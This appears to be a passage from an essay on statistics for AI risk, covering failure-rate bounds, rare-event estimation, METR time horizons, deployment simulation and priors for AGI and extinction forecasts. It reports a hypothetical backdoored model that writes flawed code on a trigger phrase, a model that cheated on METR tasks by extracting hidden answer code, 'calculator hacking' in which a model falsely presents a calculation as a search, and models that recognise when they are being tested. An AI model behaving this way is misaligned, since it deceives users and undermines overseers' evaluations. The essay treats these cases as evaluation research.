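For a record with no failures there is a short cut, the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

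(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A model with 0 failures in 3,000 tests may therefore still have a failure rate of 0.1%, and at that rate a million uses would produce 1,000 failures. The bound is a ceiling, not a best guess. (Laplace's rule of succession, which adds an assumption about the rate before testing, gives a best guess of 1 in 3,002.)

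*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs whose probability may be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. If none appear in n independent trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on their probability. Lowering that bound to 1 in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a harmful output.

The trials also have to be independent samples of what the tester wants to measure. Suppose the 3,000 tests were 100 runs each of 30 prompts. Those runs put a tight bound on the average failure rate for those 30 prompts. But if most prompts either always or never cause the failure, the tester has only 30 observations about prompts in general, and the bound on the failure rate for a new prompt is about 10%.

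In Example B, the model always writes flawed code when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. A test of 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing it. The 0.1% ceiling is correct, since the overall failure rate is one in a million, but anyone who knows the phrase can make the model write flawed code every time. The clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.997, so it should barely lower a person's credence that the disposition exists.

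### Rates too low to count

Several methods estimate low failure rates without waiting for failures to occur. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples, counting harmless answers as 0, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. In their tests, the estimates agreed with plain counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge to recognise harmful answers.

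Another model also reworded 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of answering harmfully when asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% probability for the worst rewording of that question. A rate measured for a fixed prompt therefore applies only to that exact wording, and a user who asks the same thing in other words may face a rate about 200,000 times as high. This is another instance of the reference class problem, in which the rate for each class can be measured.

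Some developers want to predict what will happen over far more prompts than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, bases its forecasts on the "elicitation probability" of a query, the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the paper forecasts how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises.

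Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the score for *Q*(*n*) rises linearly with log *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this linear relationship in the tail. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

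Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose testing shows that one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts 10<sup>−2</sup> for one query in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1</sup> for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to predict a query that elicits a harmful answer one time in ten, even if no answer in the test was harmful.

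To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from part of each set and compared the result with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of sizes and models, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

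Most of those experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it without repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the key information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of *any* harmful answer with a manageable amount of computation. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable.

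Both studies drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the sources differ. They also tested at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas companies with popular models handle billions of queries a day.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the source of the prompts matters. They look for excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power, and search for the rare cases in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme answers from a random first batch, generate variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages and a fifth of the final batch exceeds the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The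 method can give an estimate from as few as 200 runs.

They use greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the prompts, which they build from the vocabulary of a second language model. Replacing that second model substantially changed the estimates for the model under test, so they warn readers not to treat the figures as failure rates in actual use. The estimates do allow a fair comparison between models given the same artificial prompts.

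### Success rates and task length

A 90% success rate describes tasks of one kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, fits a single probability model to tasks of very different lengths. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system's fitted probability of success is 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system can work unaided.

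The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the AI model attempts each one several times. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, for example, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, about a 40% chance for a 24-hour task, and an 80% chance for a task of about 1.2 hours.

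The 50% is an average over tasks of similar length, and it is rarely the model's chance of solving a given task on a given run. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and never solved another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest. Someone who knows only that a task is about as long as the horizon should still put the chance of success at about 50%, but most of that uncertainty is epistemic, and a few trial runs would remove it. The 90% in A could likewise come from 900 tasks that the model always solves and 100 that it never solves.

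Fitting a curve to the results adds further assumptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was better than the real one. This happened because success on very short tasks is nearly certain under the formula, so a few failures on them flatten the curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

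The choice of tasks matters more, often making the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out just the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Some task lengths are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) released the current suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

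In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three different horizons from one set of runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the analyst treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
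|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by more than 24 and puts it far outside the first interval, which accounts only for variation in tasks and attempts. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't determine which row to use. That depends on whether the reader wants to know if the model can do the work honestly (the first row) or how often it will obtain a passing score (the third). Panels that forecast METR's horizon therefore have to predict both what models can do and how METR will classify attempts that involve cheating.

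METR considers none of the three figures robust and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That conclusion may be sound, but it rests on METR's judgement rather than the fitted curve.

### From the test to real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence on how well a test rate predicts the rate in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

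Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a conventional test made up of difficult prompts. The simulation compared less favorably with the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average.

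The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the software in the simulation and the software in the live product. They calculate that without these differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The weights were the same in both settings, so a description of what a tester has measured also has to include the tools, the standing instructions and the sampling software, all of which a company may change after release. New weights are a bigger change still, so a 90% success rate for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

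Usage also changes. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions account for an unknown part of this. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is a modest loss for such old data, but the data all came from ordinary chat. The researchers do not claim that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what models can do, such as access to new kinds of tools.

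Even a faithful simulation can miss rare triggers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. Sampling suspicious prompts more often can help if testers know how to recognise them. In B, anyone who deliberately planted the trigger would have chosen a phrase that testers were unlikely to try.

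The three problems so far would arise with any complicated product, but a language model can also detect whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test. The copies classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and 5.38% of those from real conversations. In alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, 62–76% of transcripts contained reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded, compared with 0.12% in real use.

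A model may detect a test without changing its behavior. If detection does change its behavior, more tests of the same kind only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. The disposition in B might even be triggered when nothing looks like a test. The simulated conversations are useful here because they resemble real ones. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, they came within a factor of 2.6 of the figure for real use.

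A short formula separates what testers have measured from what they have to judge. Let *s* be the share of uses that differ from the tests in some way that matters, *p* the failure rate under test conditions and *q* the failure rate in the other uses. The failure rate in use is then

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*.

The tests measure *p*, the failure rate in uses like those tested, given a definition of failure. Usage records can help estimate *s*, the share of uses that differ in ways that matter, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. The failure rate in those uses, *q*, remains a judgement until someone tests them. After 3,000 clean tests, *p* is at most about 0.1%. If *s* is only 1% and nothing is known about *q*, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures in a million uses, compared with 1,000 if every use were like those tested. Three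 million clean tests of the same kind would lower the limit on *p* to one in a million, but the overall limit would still be about 1%.

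## What to assign when little is known

Test records don't give the failure rate *q* for uses that nobody has tried, and for extinction (example D) there are no trials at all. Bayes' theorem still needs a starting probability. The oldest rule for choosing one is the principle of indifference, on which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based his theory of probability. It assigns each of *n* possibilities a probability of 1/*n* if a person has no reason to favour any of them over the others. Each face of a six-sided die, for example, gets 1/6.

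For D, the recipe can give almost any answer. One person might reason that AI either destroys humanity or does not, and assign extinction a probability of 1/2. Another might list twenty ways the century could go, with extinction in only one of them, and assign it 1/20. Their arithmetic is correct, but they get different answers because they divide up the possibilities differently. This defect is known as partition dependence.

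Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give the example of a 20-sided die weighted in some unknown way. A given face either comes up or does not, which suggests a probability of 50%, while counting the faces suggests 5%. 5% is clearly better, because someone who gives 50% to one face has no reason to treat the other nineteen differently, and the twenty probabilities would then add up to 10 instead of 1.

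There is no equivalent of a die's faces when the question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, will arrive by 2043. If someone thinks of 2 scenarios in which it arrives and 20 in which it does not, the principle of indifference gives a 9% probability that it arrives. If the counts are reversed, the probability is 91%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this to defend their estimate of 0.4%, which they reach by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. They argue that it looks wildly overconfident only to a reader who takes 50% as the neutral starting point. That is a fair reply to such a reader, but it doesn't support 0.4%, since anyone can lengthen the list of scenarios on either side.

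*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, claims that anyone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. No real person knows that little. Alexander expects readers to object to the number, and replies that they object because they know quite a lot, including that most technologies do not destroy the world and that AI is probably more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts.

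His advice to use what one knows is sound. The claim about zero knowledge is doubtful even for someone who knows nothing, because 50% follows only if the wording of the question determines how the possibilities are divided. If that person were asked separately whether AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war will be the first thing to destroy humanity, each would get 50%, for an impossible total of 150%. Example B has a similar problem. A forecaster who gives 50% to one hidden disposition in a released model, for lack of evidence, should do the same for a thousand others that no test has addressed, and would then expect the model to have about 500 of them.

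### Continuous quantities

Some unknowns can take any value in a range, so there is no list of possibilities to count. The obvious extension of the principle is to spread the probability evenly over the range. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the answer can then depend on which quantity is spread evenly. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the chord's two ends are spread evenly around the rim, the answer is 1/3. If its distance from the centre is spread evenly between zero and the radius, the answer is 1/2. If its midpoint is spread evenly over the area of the circle, the answer is 1/4.

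The same thing happens with forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows only that some measure of AI ability doubles every 4 to 12 months, and wants the probability that it doubles in under 6. Spreading the probability evenly over the doubling time gives 2/8, or 25%. But a doubling time of 4 to 12 months is the same as one to three doublings a year, and under 6 months means more than two a year. Spreading the probability evenly over the number of doublings a year gives 50%.

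The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem had a definite answer. Bertrand did not specify the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes argued that a solution must stay the same if the circle is slightly larger or further to one side. Only the distribution that gives 1/2 meets this requirement. He and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the lengths of the chords fitted his prediction.

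A similar argument helps with the doubling time. If the probabilities should not depend on the units, or on whether the forecaster uses time per doubling or doublings per unit of time, then intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio must get equal probability. The interval from 4 to 6 months, for example, gets as much as the one from 8 to 12. If the doubling time must lie between 4 and 12 months, the probability that it is under 6 months is ln(6/4)/ln(12/4), or 37%.

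But the forecaster still had to supply the limits. If the longest possible doubling time is 120 months instead of 12, the 37% falls to 12%. With no limits, the method breaks down, because infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to 1. Jaynes's answer also depends partly on how the straws are thrown. A person tossing them from standing height cannot aim finely enough to favour one part of the floor, but a machine that picked two random points on the rim and joined them would produce long chords a third of the time. Nobody has found a change to D that leaves the forecaster's situation the same, as moving the circle does for the straws.

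Jaynes's other proposal, maximum entropy, allows for partial knowledge. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*,

and it is larger the more evenly they are spread. The rule is to choose the most even set that agrees with everything known. In Jaynes's example, someone knows that a die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The probabilities with the highest entropy then rise steadily from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

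If a person knows nothing beyond the list of *n* outcomes, maximum entropy gives each outcome probability 1/*n*, so the result again depends on how the outcomes are divided. For continuous quantities, it also depends on the choice of scale. A participant in the forum discussion *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the usual entropy formula selects an even spread over a success rate only because it treats the rate as the natural scale. A formula written in terms of the odds would select a different distribution. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that is the same on either scale and puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 than an even spread does.

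### Laplace's rule of succession

Treating every possible success rate as equally likely leads to the formula behind many forecasts of unprecedented events. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the formula with billiard balls instead of calculus. The first ball sets a mark where it stops. Each later ball is a trial, which succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the mark and fails if it stops to the right. Since the mark could be anywhere, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

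1. After *n* failures, the marked ball is the leftmost of *n* + 1 balls.
2. Roll one more. Each of the *n* + 2 balls is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the new one is to the left of the mark with probability 1/(*n* + 2). This is the probability that the next trial succeeds.
3. If *m* more balls roll instead of one, the leftmost of all *n* + *m* + 1 balls is a new one with probability *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). This is the probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials.

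Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a probability of success of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials, as if the record also included one extra success and one extra failure. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and, as the philosopher John D. Norton recounts, expressed the result as a wager at odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Laplace added that the odds are far better for anyone who knows why the sun rises.

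In example A, with 900 successes in 1,000 tasks, the rule gives 901/1,002, or 89.9%, and Jeffreys's prior gives just under 90.0%. With that much data, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

Human-level AI is a harder case because the record contains no successes. The field of AI began at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If every year from then to 2026 counts as a failed attempt, the probability of a first success in the next ten years is 10/(70 + 10 + 1) = 10/81, or about 12.3%. Counting months instead gives 120/(840 + 120 + 1), or about 12.5%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, modify the rule so that the result does not depend on the unit of time. With no past successes, their version gives *m*/(*n* + *m*), here 10/80, or 12.5%.

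The starting date matters much more. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discusses several possible dates. The table applies Laplace's rule to them as of 2026 and adds 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom.

| First year of trying | Reason for starting there | Success within ten years |
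|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.14% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began to treat reasoning as a system of symbols | 2.6% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 27% |
| 2012 | Start of the neural network boom | 40% |

Each start date depends on a view about when failures became informative, and the rule does not determine which date to use. The spread is even wider for D. If each year without extinction since 1956 is a trial, the probability of extinction by 2100 is 74/145, or 51%. If the trials go back 300,000 years to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, it is about 0.02%.

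Besides leaving the date open, the rule makes two assumptions that hardly anyone would accept for AGI. One is that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. Davidson calculates that, on this assumption and with one-year trials, the Dartmouth researchers should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The choice of unit also matters at this early stage, since two-year trials give 83% and monthly ones 99%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, another forum discussion, warns more generally that the 50% assumption typically makes the rule overestimate the chance of unprecedented events.

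The other assumption is that success is certain to come eventually. As *m* grows, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) approaches 1, so the rule gives zero probability to human-level AI never arriving, and likewise to extinction never happening. Philosophers met this problem in the opposite form when they asked whether any number of observations could support a universal law. If the first *n* balls drawn from an urn of *N* are black, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) that all are black, which is tiny when *N* is much larger than *n*. In his history of the rule, Zabell (1989) reports that when the philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this result, people saw it as a serious setback for Laplace's attempt to justify induction by probability.

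In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that avoids a probability of zero (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). The natural way to do this is to reserve some probability for a success rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Arbital likewise suggests that even Laplace should have treated "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" as especially likely from the start.

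A small reserve of this kind has a large effect on the AI forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gave 10% to human-level AI being impossible and spread the other 90% as Laplace did. Seventy yearly failures in a row have a probability of 1 if human-level AI is impossible and 1/71 if it is possible, so the odds of impossibility rise from 1:9 to 71:9, or 89%. The chance of success in the next ten years drops from 12% to 1.4%. The failures have this much effect because the even spread made early success likely, and someone who expected a long wait would learn much less from them.

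### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to fix Laplace's rule by adding a little knowledge. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He asked how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036, defining AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that it will arrive in the next 16 years.

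His framework has four inputs: the starting date, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number that governs how quickly failures lower that probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the probability for the next trial is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which represents how firm the starting estimate is. Laplace's rule is the case with *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. For *N* = 100, fifty failures lower the probability from 1/100 to 1/150 if *v* is 1, to 1/600 if *v* is 0.1, and to 1/105 if *v* is 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and mostly used *v* = 1. With that value, the probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

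The main task is choosing *N*. Davidson treated each year as a trial and looked at four reference classes. The first was eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he thought a 25% chance of success within a century was conservative for AGI, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He estimated less than 1/130 from past technologies that transformed society, and a similar figure from well-known mathematical conjectures, which get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He used the last class to rule out implausibly high values. If scientists are now pursuing ten transformative technologies and fewer than one in twenty is likely to arrive within a decade, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100.

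Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%, with a range from 1.5% to 9%. The starting date now matters less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability only to 4.8%, because someone who expected a wait of centuries learns little from a few extra decades of failure. For very early starting dates, he gave ancient years less weight because technology progressed more slowly then, and the result was about 3%.

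Davidson then replaced years with measures of effort. When he counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, his central estimate rose to 8%, because the field had been growing unusually fast. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop one system, it rose to about 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a later starting date. After combining the three definitions and reserving an initial 10% for AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists his results for other dates as about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

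A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless because a "first trial" at AGI is not well defined and has no sensible probability. Years of research are indeed not separate attempts, but Davidson's framework does not require them to be. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, which a person can judge without imagining a trial. Another objection is that research moves in stages, so the chance of success cannot stay constant. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these models' predictions were within a factor of two of his original ones, because he did not assume a particular number of remaining steps.

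A more serious problem, which Davidson admits, is that the only evidence the framework takes from AI research itself is the amount of effort and the absence of AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his short-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then an AI system has reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad (example C), and METR has estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the omitted evidence now supports a higher figure, but in the version with yearly trials the whole period only adds six failures. The probability of AGI in the next year therefore falls from 1/364 to 1/370, and the probability for the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

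Some of Davidson's assumptions about computation are also already out of date. In his cautious case, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. One of Davidson's biological comparisons, which he did not take literally, gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by the time a training run used 10<sup>24</sup> operations, his estimate of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. Google's PaLM model used more than that in 2022 and was not AGI. Faster growth in computation therefore means more trials in the coming years, but also that more of the expected trials have already failed.

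None of this refutes the 8%, which Davidson offered as a prior to update on other evidence. Someone might accept that prior and judge recent progress to be five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. They should then raise their probability to about 30%. The factor of five is a judgement about AI, and it affects the answer as much as the choice of prior does.

### When ignorance fixes a number

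Alexander's essay contains a better argument for 50% than his remark about zero knowledge. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unspecified process whose outcomes someone has sorted into two groups and arbitrarily named "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which. He gives heads 50% in all three cases because the number describes the balance between outcomes, not how much a person knows.

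In the two cases without a fair coin, the 50% rests on a symmetry. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would leave the person guessing with the same information, so nothing could justify giving heads 60% and tails 40%. Any reasonable person with that information has to give 50%, just as the auditor with the lottery-picked model had to give 0.3. These probabilities are objective in the evidential sense, even though the biased coin's chance of landing heads is not 50%. The 5% for a face of the weighted die is objective in the same sense, provided that whoever weighted it is as likely to have favoured one face as another.

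Swapping the labels "extinction" and "survival" changes the question, as does swapping "AGI by 2036" and "no AGI by 2036". No ignorance prior for these outcomes deserves to be called objective, because competent people can choose different partitions, scales or starting dates and get answers that differ by a factor of ten or more. Davidson likewise describes his probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and expects other people using the framework to reach different results.

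Some priors are still indefensible. A 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research conflicts with what is known about ambitious projects, and Davidson thought a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify. In his framework, decades of failure are not enough to push the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Someone who wants a lower figure without using other evidence has to argue that, even in 1956, AGI was likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

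## When evidence brings forecasters together

An ignorance prior for extinction by 2100 (example D) can be 0.02% or 51%, depending on when someone starts counting. Many Bayesians think such differences matter less than they seem, because people who start far apart should move closer together as they learn the same facts. Whether this happens depends on how strict the rules of rational belief are and on what kind of facts they learn.

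### What coherence requires

Subjective Bayesians, who follow de Finetti, require only that people's credences obey the probability axioms and change by Bayes' theorem. The Dutch book from the Olympiad example supports the first requirement, and David Lewis devised a similar argument for the second.

Suppose a tester gives 50% to a model's having a hidden trigger (example B). An alarm test goes off for 80% of models with a trigger and 20% of models without one. The tester therefore expects an alarm with probability 50%, and by Bayes' theorem should move to 80% if it sounds. Instead, the tester plans to move only to 60%. An opponent who knows this offers two bets before the test:

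- The tester pays 80 for a ticket worth 100 if the model has a trigger. If the alarm stays silent, the opponent refunds the 80.
- The tester pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 if the alarm sounds.

Both prices are fair by the tester's own credences. If the alarm stays silent, the tester gets the 80 back and loses the 10. If it sounds, the tester makes 10 on the second ticket, but now thinks the first ticket is worth only 60 and sells it back at that price, losing 20. The tester loses 10 either way. A similar pair of bets guarantees a loss for someone who plans to change their credence too much.

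The tester could refuse to bet, but would still be valuing the same ticket, in the same circumstances, at both 80 and 60. The argument shows that inconsistency. It does not count against someone who starts at 1% and updates correctly, because no opponent can construct a sure loss for them. Coherence also does not determine how strongly most evidence counts. Known alarm rates fix the likelihood ratio in this example at 4, but nobody has data on how often various warning signs precede extinction.

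### One reasonable credence or several

Objective Bayesians add rules, such as matching known frequencies and otherwise spreading probability as evenly as the evidence allows. The strictest of them accept uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one credence in a given claim. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes permits several.

The philosopher Roger White gave what is probably the best argument for uniqueness. In a version adapted to D, the evidence permits both 10% and 95%, and a forecaster knows this. The forecaster could study AI for months and arrive at one of the two, or take a pill that makes them believe one of the two at random. If both results are equally reasonable, the months of study seem pointless. Since the pill is plainly a bad way to form an opinion, White concludes that the evidence cannot permit both.

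Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people weigh evidence by standards, such as how much to trust a long theoretical argument compared with a track record. Someone whose standards lead to 10% expects that figure to be more accurate than 95%, so they have a reason to refuse the pill, even if they admit that a reasonable person with other standards would say 95%. The permissivist can then ask which standards are correct. The ignorance priors tried to answer that question but failed for D.

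Uniqueness could be true even without an agreed method, because there can be a correct answer that nobody knows how to find. But a forecaster who relies on uniqueness to call someone else's figure unreasonable has to say what that person got wrong, and for D this usually means arguing about standards. For A, where a model has solved 900 of 1,000 tasks, even most permissivists would reject a credence of 20%.

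### The convergence theorems

If enough evidence arrives, the dispute may stop mattering in practice. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a simple version of this result in 1954. Suppose two people are trying to decide whether the model in A has a success rate of 80% or 90%. Each success is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as probable at the higher rate, and each failure is half as probable. After 9 successes in 10 tasks, the likelihood ratio in favor of the higher rate is only about 1.4. After 900 in 1,000, it is about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Someone who initially gave the higher rate one chance in a million would then be practically certain of it.

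Savage's result holds only if each person gives the true hypothesis a probability above 0, the probabilities of the observations differ between hypotheses, and comparable observations keep arriving. Example B fails the second condition if no test includes the trigger phrase, because every clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962. Two people watch the same endless series of observations, which need not be alike. Before it begins, they agree on which events in the series have probability 0, but may disagree about everything else. Each can then be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for future events will shrink towards zero.

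The condition is stronger than it looks, because it covers events that only the whole series could settle. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another is certain of 90%, both regard every finite run of tosses as possible. But each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so no run of tosses will make them agree. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that when the condition fails, the same evidence can permanently polarise rational people.

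Neither theorem gives a date by which forecasters will agree. D is about an observable event, so anyone alive in 2101 will agree on whether it is true, but that will be too late to help a government decide what to do now.

How fast forecasters converge depends on the likelihood ratios. The table shows two people who start at 1% and 50% and agree on the strength of every piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Started at 1% | Started at 50% |
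|---|---|---|
| One piece with ratio 20 | 17% | 95% |
| A second piece with ratio 20 | 80% | 99.8% |
| A third piece with ratio 20 | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| Any number of pieces with ratio 1 | 1% | 50% |

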